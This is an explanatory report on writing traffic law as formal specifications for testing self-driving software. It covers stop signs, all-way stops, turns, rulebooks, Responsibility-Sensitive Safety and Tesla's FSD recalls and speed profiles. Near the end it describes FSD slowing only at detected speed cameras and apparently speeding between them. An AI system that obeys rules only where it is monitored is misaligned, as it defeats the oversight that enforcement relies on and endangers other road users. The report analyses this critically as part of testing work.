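The full rule also mixes units. "And" compares a margin in metres per second with a margin in metres and keeps the lower one. If a car stops completely with its bumper 5 centimetres behind the line, the smallest margin is 0.05, so an exemplary stop scores near zero. Dividing each margin by its own limit, *e* or *D*, makes them comparable, but the evaluator still has to decide how many centimetres matter as much as 0.1 m/s.

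### Where the simple rule breaks

The formula assumes a painted line, a clear view, no other cars in the lane and a driver who stops close to the line. At many stop signs, at least one of these conditions isn't met.

If there is no stop line, *d* is undefined until someone draws a virtual one. California's statute lists the possible stopping places in order, so a program can use the first one on the map. If the map contains none and the evaluator adds none, every car counts as compliant under the formula that Maierhofer and colleagues wrote, without any warning, because no car ever "passes the stop line" and the rule never applies. If the evaluator does draw a line, misplacing it by half a metre uses up half of a one-metre stopping zone.

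If a hedge or a parked van hides the cross street, a driver who stops only at the line can't see whether it is safe to cross. A car on the cross street at 30 mph covers 13.4 metres per second, so a driver who needs four seconds to get across has to see about 54 metres along it. A careful driver stops at the line, creeps forward until the view opens and stops again if something is coming. The first stop satisfies the simple formula, so this driver passes the test, but so does one who stops at the line and then accelerates into the cross street without a clear view.

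To catch the second driver, the evaluator needs another rule for the stretch between the line and the cross street. For example, the car must stay below some creeping speed while the visible distance is less than 54 metres. The evaluator can't calculate the visible distance from speed and position alone. It can use a detailed map that shows hedges and buildings, but the map won't show parked vans. It can also use the car's own perception software, but any error in the software's estimate of the visible distance will carry over into the test. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed that the car has an unobstructed view of the intersection.

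In a queue, a car may stop several times before it reaches the sign. The second car in line usually stops with its front bumper about six metres back, which is the length of the car ahead plus a gap. If *D* is ten metres, this stop counts, and the driver passes the test even after following the first car through without stopping at the line. With a small *D*, that driver would fail, but so would a lone driver who stops four metres back, perhaps to leave room for a turning lorry.

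No single value of *D* works well for both cases, so the test should also check whether another car stands between the bumper and the line. Schwammberger and Alves use a similar condition in their spatial logic, which describes what lies in front of a car along its lane. A stop sign counts as "ahead" only if the road between the car and the sign is free. For the second car in a queue, this becomes true when the first car leaves. With this check, an evaluator could allow a larger *D* for cars at the head of the queue.

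### Whose turn it is at an all-way stop

At an all-way stop, a car can halt perfectly and still break the rules by going out of turn. Bozga and Sifakis (2021), in *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, put five published rules for these intersections into logic:

1. A driver who arrives when no other vehicles are present may go.
2. A driver who finds other cars already there lets them go first.
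3. If two cars arrive at the same time, the car on the right goes first.
4. If two cars arrive at the same time from opposite sides, with nobody to the right of either, both may go if both are going straight. A car going straight goes before one that is turning.
5. If two cars arrive at the same time from opposite sides and one is turning right and the other left, the one turning right goes first.

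The formulas do not always match the English rules. Under the formula for rule 2, a car approaching the sign must stay out of the intersection until no other car is in it. The English rule covers only the cars that were there first, but the formula also covers cars that arrive later, so at a busy crossing a driver would have to let them go ahead too.

When one car is going straight and another is turning, the formula for rule 4 requires only that the car going straight *eventually* enters. If the turning car cuts across first and the other car goes afterwards, both have satisfied the formula. Rule 5 has the same fault. A monitor built on these two formulas would miss the offence they are meant to detect. The fix is to require the turning car to wait at its entrance until the other car has entered, as the formula for rule 3 does.

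Rule 3 creates a different problem when four cars arrive together, because every driver has someone on the right. The formula keeps each car at its entrance until the car on its right is in the intersection, so no car can enter before its right-hand neighbour. The cars can't wait forever either, because "until" requires the other car to enter at some point. They can therefore satisfy the formula only by all entering at the same instant, and if they are going straight, they would collide.

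Exact ties are rare in recordings with fine timing, so an evaluator would normally treat arrivals within, say, half a second as simultaneous. This makes a deadlock possible with only three cars. Suppose A arrives from the south at 0 seconds, B from the east at 0.4 seconds and C from the north at 0.8 seconds, and C is turning left across A's path. A and B count as tied, so A yields to B, which is on its right. B and C also count as tied, so B yields to C for the same reason. But C arrived too long after A to count as tied with it, so C yields to A, and none of the cars can go.

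The order of arrival depends on *e*, the speed below which a car counts as standing still. Bozga and Sifakis measure a car's waiting time from the moment its speed reaches zero, but with real data the measurement has to start when the speed falls below *e*. Suppose one car brakes at 1 m/s² and falls below 0.5 m/s at time zero, and a second car brakes at 3 m/s² and falls below 0.5 m/s a tenth of a second later. The first car arrives first if *e* is 0.5 m/s, but the second does if *e* is 0.1 m/s. The second car falls below 0.1 m/s at 0.23 seconds, and the first at 0.40 seconds. A car that rolls through without ever falling below *e* has no arrival time.

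Rules written for one country can also be wrong for another. Maierhofer and colleagues rank drivers in Germany by the signs they face. If two drivers have equal rank, the one coming from the right goes first, regardless of who arrived first. At an American all-way stop, every driver faces the same sign, so under these rules a driver who had waited ten seconds would have to give way to a car just pulling up on the right if going first would endanger it. Maierhofer and colleagues write that their rules could easily be adapted for other countries, but adapting them to an all-way stop would require at least a new predicate for who arrived first.

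The deadlocks disappear if something outside the cars sets the order of priority. Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues studied intersections where a central system gives each vehicle a place in a fixed list (*Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections*, 2024). Each vehicle must eventually reach its goal, always obey the traffic rules and never be in danger of colliding with a vehicle higher on the list. The vehicle at the top yields to nobody, so the vehicles can't end up waiting for each other. The researchers tested the method on a simulated T-intersection. An ordinary all-way stop has no such system, so drivers have to settle the order themselves.

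### Courtesy and eye contact

Drivers also settle the order in ways the rules don't cover. Someone with the right of way may wave another driver through. In a four-car tie, one driver edges forward or catches another's eye, and the others wait. A recording of positions and speeds doesn't capture waves or eye contact, so a test based on rule 3 would mark a driver who was waved through as having gone out of turn.

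A test could allow for this by treating hesitation as permission, so another driver may go if the one with priority has not moved after a set number of seconds. If the wait is too short, slow drivers regularly lose their turn, and a car may set off just as the hesitant driver does. A longer wait makes the test mark ordinary courtesy as a violation. Video of the intersection would help set the length of the wait, because a person could label the moments when drivers wave others through.

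When a car is using driver-assistance software, another driver may take a nod from the person behind the wheel as a promise to wait. But the software controls when the car moves off, and it may not detect the nod. If the car starts to move, the supervising driver has to brake to keep the promise. In a recording without video of the driver, that braking looks like an unexplained hesitation.

### How well the published rules have held up in tests

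Researchers have tested few of these formulas on real traffic.

| Work | Rules | How tested |
|---|---|---|
| Schwammberger and Alves | Three of the 14 junction rules in Britain's Highway Code, including the stop sign | No simulation; they left that to future work |
| Bozga and Sifakis | All-way stops, roundabouts and traffic lights | They outline a monitor but report no test on driving data |
| Maierhofer and colleagues | Five German intersection rules: stop sign, traffic light, right before left, priority and left turns | Recorded traffic at two intersections, simulated traffic and hand-made scenes |
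| Arfvidsson and colleagues | A fixed priority order at managed intersections | A simulated T-intersection |

Schwammberger and Alves also describe earlier work by Karimi and Duggirala, who translated rules for intersections without signs or lights from California's driver handbook. In a driving simulator, cars that followed those rules behaved more realistically than cars under the simulator's own first-come, first-served controller. This is evidence that software can follow such rules when driving, but not that it can use them to find violations in recordings.

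Only Maierhofer and colleagues checked a stop-sign formula against real drivers. They used recordings from two German intersections with signs and found that about 90 per cent of vehicles complied. Most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign and so couldn't break the rule, which is why Maierhofer and colleagues call the 90 per cent low. The relevant rate is the share of drivers facing the sign who stopped. If 200 of 1,000 vehicles had passed a stop sign, for example, 90 per cent overall compliance would mean that 100 of those 200 broke the rule.

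The drivers who violated the rule either passed the line slowly without stopping or stopped on the line or just beyond it. Human drivers could plausibly make both mistakes, which suggests that the formula works roughly as intended. But with a required stop of three seconds, the test would also fail any driver who stopped fully for two seconds.

An evaluator who draws a scene by hand, unlike one who uses a recording, knows the right verdict in advance, so a wrong answer must come from the formula or the program. Maierhofer and colleagues drew scenes for all five rules because the recorded and simulated traffic might not contain every situation. They left out pedestrians, cyclists, police signals and congestion.

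Once several rules are written as formulas, a computer can also check whether they conflict. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running models of different Highway Code rules in parallel to find pairs that may conflict. The circle in rule 3 shows that a single rule can also conflict with itself when enough cars are present.

### Language models as translators of traffic law

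Writing these formulas by hand is slow, and traffic law varies by country and state, so researchers have begun to use large language models to translate the rules. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, a framework that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo to turn rules from the German regulations and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, into MTL formulas.

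*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) translates written traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, in four steps. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving scenarios from traffic law. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models to draft STL specifications, then uses those specifications to generate dangerous scenes for testing.

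An error rate for such a translator means little unless we know what counts as an error. The easiest check is whether the output is a valid formula, but the flawed version of rule 171 would pass it. A second method compares the output with a formula written by an expert. This can mark a correct answer as wrong, because two formulas may look different but mean the same thing, as G φ and ¬F ¬φ do. It also relies on the expert's formula being correct. If that formula were the published LTL version of rule 171, the comparison would reject a translation that correctly required the car to stop and accept one that reproduced the loophole.

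A better check is to run the formula on short drives for which people have already agreed the verdict. For a stop sign, a useful set would include:

- a full stop at the line
- a roll at 2 m/s through an empty intersection
- a stop six metres back in a queue, followed by a roll over the line
- a first stop with the bumper already past the line
- a car that ignores the sign at 30 mph

The second drive would expose the loophole in rule 171, the third a stopping zone that is too long, and the fifth a formula that misses fast cars. These checks work equally well on formulas written by people.

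Even a low error rate per rule adds up over a whole traffic code. If a translator got 95 per cent of rules right and its mistakes were independent, it would have about a 49 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 14) of getting all 14 British junction rules right, so somebody would still have to check each formula.

Language models are better suited to codification than to concretization. A model can turn "stop at the limit line" into F Gₕ (*v* < *e* ∧ 0 ≤ *d* ≤ *D*), but California's statute gives no values for *e*, *D* and *h*. If a generated formula contains a three-second hold, that figure came from the model or its training data, and the evaluator has to decide whether to keep it.

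## Specifying turns, lane choice and rules that conflict

An evaluator can judge a stop mostly from one car's speed and position. Whether a turn was correct also depends on what other road users were about to do, which traffic law covers with words such as "safe" and "reasonable". Rule 170 of Britain's Highway Code, which Schwammberger and Alves reproduce, requires drivers to wait for a "safe gap" before crossing or joining the road. In the LTL version of the rule, the safe gap is a single true-or-false symbol. The formula specifies what the driver may do once the symbol is true, but somebody still has to write the program that determines when it is true.

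### The four behaviours in recall 23V-085

On January 25, 2023, NHTSA told Tesla it had concerns about FSD Beta in four road situations and asked for a recall. Tesla agreed on February 7 "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) that the software could in rare circumstances infringe "local traffic laws or customs" before some drivers intervened. It gave no cause, but said it had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries or deaths.

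| Behaviour Tesla listed | What a specification has to settle |
|---|---|
| Driving through an intersection on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for a while | Whether the car could still have stopped, and how soon the light would turn red |
| How long the car stands still at some stop signs, especially with nobody else there | The minimum length of a stop |
| Adjusting speed in variable speed zones, based on detected signs and the driver's speed offset | Which limit applies, where it begins, and whether the driver's setting can override it |
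| Changing lanes out of some turn-only lanes to go straight | What the car should do once its lane no longer fits its route |

Whether a car should stop for a yellow light depends partly on how long the light will stay yellow. A car travelling at 30 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 37 metres to stop. If the yellow lasts three seconds, the same car can cover 40 metres before the red. A car 60 metres away when the light turns yellow should therefore stop, and one 20 metres away should continue. But if the cameras first see the light when it is already yellow, the software can't determine how much of the three seconds is left.

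Tesla and the regulator also described two of the behaviours differently. Tesla wrote of "the perceived duration of the vehicle's static position" at stop signs, which suggests that the car stopped but too briefly for some observers. NHTSA's own recall notice (2023) described cars entering the intersection "without coming to a complete stop". The car Tesla described would fail the stop-sign test on the hold time *h*, whereas the car NHTSA described would fail because it never got below the speed threshold *e*. A longer programmed wait would fix the first fault but might not affect the second.

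Tesla's and NHTSA's descriptions of the turn-only lane differ in a similar way. Tesla described the car moving out of the lane, which can be lawful if it does so early enough and across a broken line. NHTSA described a car driving straight through the intersection while still in the lane. As a remedy, Tesla promised an update that would "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers", so a tester could not tell from the filing what counted as a pass.

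### An unprotected left turn

In an unprotected left turn, a driver crosses the path of oncoming traffic without the protection of a green arrow. US state laws generally require the driver to yield to any oncoming car close enough to be a hazard. Traffic engineers use the term "gap acceptance" for the driver's decision about whether there is enough time to turn before the next oncoming car arrives.

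Suppose a car is waiting to turn and has to travel 17 metres before its rear bumper is clear of the oncoming lanes. It starts moving after half a second and accelerates at 2 m/s². The time it needs is:

0.5 + √(2 × 17 / 2) = 4.6 seconds

An oncoming car at 30 mph covers 62 metres in that time. With a one-second safety margin, the software should turn only if the nearest oncoming car is at least 5.6 seconds away, which is 75 metres at 30 mph.

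This rule depends on accurate inputs. If the oncoming car is actually doing 40 mph, it covers the 75 metres in 4.2 seconds and, unless its driver brakes, arrives before the turning car has cleared the lane. If the turning car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, it needs 5.3 seconds and most of the margin disappears. A driving profile with gentler acceleration therefore also needs longer gaps.

A turning car must also allow for pedestrians, because someone crossing the side street can force it to stop halfway through the turn, in the path of oncoming traffic. Before the car sets off, the software has to predict whether the far crosswalk will be free in four seconds. Schwammberger and Alves's logic can't express this because it treats a pedestrian as a static object that is either on the road or absent, so it can't describe someone walking towards the kerb.

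Judging the turn from a recording is also hard. If the oncoming driver braked, the cars may have had plenty of room between them, and a test that measures only the final distance would pass a turning driver who failed to yield. A better test uses the oncoming car's speed when the turning car set off to calculate when the oncoming car would have arrived without braking. This can still be unfair to the turning driver if the oncoming car was slowing down anyway, perhaps to make its own turn.

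A test that penalises only turns into short gaps would give a perfect score to a car that never turns. The evaluator therefore needs a second measure, such as how many gaps of eight seconds or more the car let pass.

### A right turn on red

Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a local rule forbids it. The stop-sign formula covers the stop. The driver must then yield to people in the crosswalk and to traffic on the cross street.

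The gap calculation changes because a turning car joins the traffic rather than crossing it. A car accelerating at 2 m/s² takes 6.7 seconds to reach 30 mph and travels 45 metres in that time, while a car already on the cross street at 30 mph travels 90 metres. To avoid slowing that car at all, the turning driver needs a gap of about 45 metres plus a safe following distance. Most drivers would accept a smaller gap and expect the other car to slow a little, but "yield" doesn't specify how much braking is acceptable, so an evaluator would have to choose a limit, such as 1 m/s².

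Local bans on turning on red are easy to write as a formula but hard to keep up to date. Some signs forbid the turn only at certain hours or when pedestrians are present. New York City forbids it everywhere except where a sign allows it. In most American cities, a car that misses a "no turn on red" sign turns unlawfully, whereas in New York a car that misses a sign permitting the turn only waits for the green. Software that uses the wrong city's default could break the law at many intersections even if it reads every sign correctly.

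### A turn-only lane entered by mistake

Suppose a car is in a right-turn-only lane, but its planned route goes straight on. If it crosses the stop line in that lane, the law requires it to leave by the road on the right. A computer can check whether it did from a map and a record of the car's path, without predicting anybody's behaviour.

The car can also lawfully turn right and find a new route, which usually adds a minute or two. Going straight breaks the law, and stopping in the lane to wait for a gap blocks the drivers behind. Software that treats its route as fixed will count the right turn as a failure and may go straight instead. But FSD may also have misread the arrows on the road, in which case the driving policy acted correctly on wrong information about the lane.

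One remedy is to remove unlawful options before the software chooses a manoeuvre. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes a system by Han and colleagues that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and deletes any manoeuvre that would break them. If the system deletes "go straight", the car in the turn-only lane has to turn.

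Leaving the lane earlier would be better, but the software must plan far enough ahead to do so. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck as it nears a no-overtaking sign. At each moment the car obeys the rules within its planning horizon, the period it plans for. By the time the sign comes within that horizon, the car has no room to finish overtaking or drop back, so it can't avoid a violation. Similarly, if a lane change takes four seconds, a car at 30 mph needs 54 metres to complete it, but a three-second horizon covers only 40.

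### Exceptions and conflicts

Deleting unlawful manoeuvres doesn't work when every option breaks some rule or when the law makes exceptions. If a delivery van blocks the lane on a street with a double yellow line, the driver behind can wait or cross the line. Some US states let drivers cross it to get around an obstruction if the way is clear.

An evaluator can write that exception into the rule, so that crossing the line to get around the van is not a violation, or keep the rule absolute and accept that the software sometimes breaks it for a good reason. The same driving counts as a violation only under the absolute rule.

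A full stop with a fast car close behind is a harder case. Suppose a car nears the stop line at 2.5 m/s, and another car follows 10 metres behind at 9 m/s (20 mph). If the front car brakes to a stop at 2 m/s², the driver behind has 11.6 metres to stop. A driver who reacts at once can stop in time by braking at 3.5 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. A driver who takes one second to react has only 2.6 metres left and will hit the car in front. If the front car had kept rolling, this driver could have avoided the collision by braking at 6 m/s², which most cars can manage on a dry road.

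So rolling through a stop sign sometimes prevents a crash. But the exception depends on a guess about how quickly the driver behind will react, and the front car may have created the problem by braking late. The exception also can't justify the function that Tesla removed in 2022, since none of that function's seven conditions required a car behind.

### Rulebooks: ranking the rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a way to specify which rule takes priority when rules conflict. They used the method at nuTonomy, the self-driving car company where they worked. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene. A rulebook ranks a set of these rules by priority, but may leave some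 pairs unranked.

Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* breaks more badly than *y* does, *x* breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a stationary obstacle in the lane. The car's options include squeezing past within the lane and crossing the lane boundary to leave more room.

| Rule, highest rank first | Squeeze past | Cross the boundary |
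|---|---|---|
| Do not get stuck behind the obstacle | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 1 |
| Keep a minimum distance from obstacles | 1 | 0 |
| Keep the path short | Shorter | Longer |

The comparison starts with the highest-ranked rule. Neither option leaves the car stuck, so the comparison moves to the next rule, which is to stay in the lane. Squeezing past keeps the car in its lane, so it is the better option and the lower rules have no effect. If the distance rule ranks above the lane rule, crossing the boundary is better. If the rulebook doesn't rank those two rules against each other, neither option is better and the developer may choose. Censi and colleagues ran both full rankings in the planning software for a test car. The car stayed in its lane under one and crossed the boundary under the other.

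The scores matter as well as the ranking, because they determine what the car does once it has to break a rule. If speeding always scores 1, a car that has exceeded the limit for one second can't lower its score by slowing down. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed.

Rules can come from local custom as well as law. Censi and colleagues mention the "Massachusetts left", in which a driver turns left as soon as the light goes green, before oncoming cars start moving. Tesla uses the phrase "laws or customs" as if the two agreed, but a rulebook would have to rank them.

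### Problems with strict ranking

Under a strict ranking of rules, the software will break a lower rule by any amount to avoid even the smallest breach of a higher one. If staying in the lane ranks above making progress, the car will wait behind a stopped delivery van until the van moves. If keeping one metre from obstacles ranks above staying in the lane, the car will cross a double yellow line to avoid passing an obstacle one centimetre too close.

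Censi and colleagues partly avoid this by letting developers give two rules equal rank and add their scores together with weights. They did this for a car that had to change lanes near an intersection to get around a stationary vehicle. One score penalised changing lanes too near the intersection, and the other penalised sharp steering. The planned path changed with the weight on steering. Weighting makes the planner more flexible, but someone has to decide how much sharp steering to accept in exchange for one metre of lane-change distance. Researchers are still studying the mathematics of such weights, as in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026).

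The number of rules is another difficulty. NuTonomy's production software had about 15, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs. Censi and colleagues proposed sorting the rules into about a dozen ranked groups. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, also uses categories, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and its rankings can change with the situation. For an ambulance on duty, for example, progress may rank above road compliance, which allows driving against traffic.

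It is also unclear who should choose the ranking. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues made two phantom vehicles suddenly appear to the planner about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit more slowly. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle, a harder crash but one it was not to blame for. Censi and colleagues argue that public debate and regulation, not engineers, should settle such priorities.

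They left open how to plan quickly with a rulebook, which researchers have since worked on. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines ranked rules with STL. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) is about using rulebooks in a real-time planner.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

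Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, started from the legal duty to take reasonable care. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, and called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
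- Don't insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you can't see well.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The best-known part is the safe following distance. Let *v* be the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear car has a response time *ρ*, during which it may still accelerate at up to *a*, and afterwards it brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. Then:

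safe distance = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

The first two terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must start braking within its response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the assumptions hold.

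Those assumptions largely determine the safe distance. For two cars at 30 mph, with *ρ* at 0.5 seconds, *a* at 2 m/s², *b* at 4 m/s² and *B* at 8 m/s², it is about 22 metres. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², it drops to 13 metres. If the front car might stop instantly, as in a collision, it rises to 33 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they define what drivers may reasonably expect of each other.

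### What RSS leaves to traffic law

RSS takes as given which route has priority at an intersection. A stop sign or a red light matters only because it gives priority to the other route. A car that rolls through a clearly visible, empty all-way stop therefore breaks no RSS rule, since nobody there has priority over it. A car that goes straight from a turn-only lane while keeping safe distances also breaks no RSS rule. RSS rules would not have flagged either behaviour in the Tesla recalls whenever no other road user was close.

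RSS also requires less yielding than the law does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car without priority enter the intersection as long as the car with priority can stop in time. They consider this crucial in dense traffic. In the left-turn example, an oncoming driver at 30 mph who takes one second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 44 metres to stop, using the same value of *a*. But the turning car needs 62 metres of clear road to cross without affecting that driver. If the oncoming car is 50 metres away, RSS would allow the turn, but a police officer might well call it a failure to yield.

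When a fast car approaches from behind, the basic rules put the whole duty to avoid a crash on the rear driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if the front car also had to speed up, it could face contradictory duties, because the car ahead of it might be braking. But the fifth rule could still require the front car to move forward if that would avoid the crash without endangering anyone else. They call such an escape "legal" when it respects the model's own limits, regardless of what the stop sign requires. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives a similar example, in which a car must swerve across lane lines to avoid an object if it can do so without causing another collision. A rulebook that ranks avoiding collisions first gives the same result.

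### Criticisms of RSS, and the replies

Mobileye claimed in *Implementing the RSS Model* that a car following RSS "will never cause an accident". Whether this is true depends on how "cause" is defined and on whether the car has correct values for the quantities in the formula. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) points out that if information reaches the two cars with a delay, they may calculate different times for when the situation became dangerous, and so reach different conclusions about which car failed to respond.

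The mathematics has also needed corrections. Braun (2018), in *Minimum safe distance*, fixed a small error in the original derivation. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a larger gap. The formula compares where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens while both are still slowing down, which is possible when the rear car has much better brakes. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case.

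*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that RSS describes the cars' motion in equations but never states its rules in a formal logic, so nobody can derive what follows from them. It also noted that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers the first objection. It states RSS for cars driving one behind the other in a form that a theorem prover (a program that checks proofs) can process, and proves that the cars don't collide. That proof doesn't cover turns, and no proof can settle how assertive a driver may be.

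The most practical criticism concerns road conditions. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances for two cars at 25 m/s (56 mph) with different brakes and road surfaces. The results ranged from 1.4 metres to 727 metres, with the longest for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. Software that assumed a dry road would be unsafe in winter, but it could not always assume the worst either, because other drivers would not tolerate the gaps it left.

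Their reply, which Intel funded and one of its employees co-wrote, was to divide driving conditions into small regions, such as flat dry road or steep icy road, and prove safety separately within each. The car then switches between regions according to the weather, its maps and what it observes. When the temperature is near freezing, for instance, it could switch to a more cautious region before it reaches a bridge. This allows shorter following distances on good roads, but the proof holds only if the car has chosen the right region. A car that treats an icy bridge as dry will follow too closely.

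*Vision Zero* (2019) also adapts RSS to driver assistance, where a person is driving, as a preventive braking system that slows the car when its distance from other road users becomes unsafe. This braking could reduce the harm from a badly chosen left turn, but it would not make the car yield, stop at an empty intersection or obey lane arrows.

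## Tracing an unlawful behaviour to a setting, a coded rule or a learned habit

When a car fails one of these tests, the evaluator doesn't know why. The car may have missed the sign, or its driving policy may have made it roll through because of a setting, a coded rule or a habit learned from human drivers. The repair depends on the cause, because engineers can't simply delete a learned habit the way Tesla deleted its rolling-stop function in 2022.

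NHTSA (2025) drew a similar distinction when it wrote to Tesla in December 2025 about alleged traffic violations by FSD. The agency planned to assess whether the software could "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" traffic signals, signs and lane markings. A video of a car rolling past a stop sign doesn't show whether the software failed to detect the sign or detected it and responded wrongly.

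Someone who can't see the code can still narrow down the cause. The easiest step is to read what the maker has published. The next is to drive the same route under different profiles, and the last is to switch each suspected trigger on and off.

### What Tesla published about its profiles

In 2021, a tester could have traced the rolling stops to a setting by reading Tesla's descriptions of the Average and Assertive profiles, which both mentioned them. But CarExpert later tied the recalled function to Assertive and did not mention Average. A tester who relied on that account might have compared the two profiles, seen the car roll through stops in both, and concluded that the profile made no difference. The tester would have needed to compare Assertive with Chill, whose description did not mention rolling stops.

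Some critics attributed behaviour to the Assertive setting that Tesla had not described. Streetsblog California's *Why Tesla Can Program Its Cars to Break Road Safety Laws* (2022) said the setting would make the car tailgate, pass other cars unsafely and roll through certain stops. Tesla had documented the rolling stops, but otherwise wrote only that the car would follow at a smaller distance, change lanes for speed more often and stay in passing lanes. Determining whether the car tailgates requires measuring its following distance.

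Tesla renamed its Average and Assertive profiles Standard and Hurry in 2024. Visconti reported in *Tesla FSD update makes speed profiles available on more roads* that the profiles worked only on highways until that November, when version 12.5.6.2 extended them to any road with a limit of 50 mph or more. If a recording from that period shows the car rolling through a stop sign on a 30 mph street, the profile was probably not the cause, because it had no effect there.

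In October 2025 Tesla added a slower profile, Sloth, in version 14, and a faster one, Mad Max, about a week later in version 14.1.2. Electrek's *Tesla brings back ‘Mad Max’ ‘Full Self-Driving’ mode that ignores speed limits* traces the second name to 2018, when Tesla used it for bolder lane changes in Autopilot, FSD's predecessor. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.15.7* (2026), "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." Drivers can no longer set the exact maximum offset from the speed limit with the scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which now changes the profile instead.

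Tesla's Model Y manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes all five profiles. Only the description of Sloth says the car will keep to the speed limit, and none of the five mentions stop signs. Elsewhere in the manual, Tesla says that FSD stops at signs "as necessary" and warns drivers never to predict where it will stop or continue. Unlike Assertive, then, Mad Max has no documented rolling stop, though Tesla could still have coded one without describing it.

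The documents are also inconsistent. The Brake Confirm setting makes the driver press the brake pedal before the car sets off by itself. It is on by default in the manual but off by default in the August 2026 release notes, probably because the two cover different versions or markets. An evaluator should record the test car's version number and look for the matching release notes.

Some people inspect the software itself. Armstrong reports in *Tesla Expected to Add Speed Camera Locations, New Routing Options* that in 2023 a hacker known as Green found code for speed-camera and red-light-camera awareness in FSD Beta 11.4.8.1. Three years later, Tesla announced that FSD would slow for speed cameras. Such code can show that a company is working on a feature, but not that the feature is active in customers' cars.

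### What people saw the faster profiles do

Electrek reported that within a day of Mad Max's release, people had seen it rolling through stop signs and driving more than 15 mph over the limit. Electrek is a frequent critic of Tesla and gave no count of either behaviour.

Teslarati, a friendlier outlet, published more exact figures in *Tesla tinkering with Speed Profiles on FSD v14.2.1 has gone too far*. Its writer found that Hurry drove at most 10 mph over the limit, while Standard held to 4 or 5 mph over. Mad Max roughly matched the surrounding traffic, which he said often reached the low to mid-80s in a 55 mph zone. He complained that fixed offsets made the car too slow for that traffic.

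Reuters (2026) interviewed nine former data labelers, the workers who annotate video from customers' cars to train FSD. Five of them said the clips regularly showed speeding, and that engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One said Teslas often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Mad Max appeared, and another recalled a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions. The labelers saw only the clips managers assigned them, so their accounts can't show how common such speeds were.

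| Profile | Tesla's description | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | At or below the speed limit | – |
| Chill | Slower lanes, few lane changes | – |
| Standard | "Normal speed", adjusted to the flow of traffic | 4–5 mph over the limit (Teslarati, one owner) |
| Hurry | Faster, more lane changes | Up to 10 mph over (same owner) |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes | Speed of surrounding traffic (same owner); rolling stops and more than 15 mph over (Electrek); 20–30 mph over (Reuters, one former labeler) |

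The steady offsets under Standard and Hurry look like numbers an engineer typed in. People don't hold a speed of exactly 10 mph over the limit, so a network that had only copied them probably wouldn't either. Mad Max's behaviour could come from a coded instruction to match traffic or from imitating human drivers.

### Speed cameras and driver monitoring in version 15

According to the November 2026 release notes for version 15, which Teslarati reproduced, FSD can now slow down when it detects a speed camera. The driver can cancel the slowdown by pressing the accelerator or choosing a faster profile. After the driver cancels twice at the same camera, the car saves the location and no longer slows there.

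Tesla did not say what speed the car slows to. Under the faster profiles, the car probably exceeds the limit between cameras, since a car already driving at the limit has no reason to slow down. A tester can check this by measuring the car's speed 300 metres before a camera, at the camera and 300 metres beyond it. If the car does 65, 55 and 65 mph in a 55 mph zone under Hurry, and a steady 55 under Sloth, a misread limit is an unlikely explanation, because the car slowed to exactly the limit at the camera.

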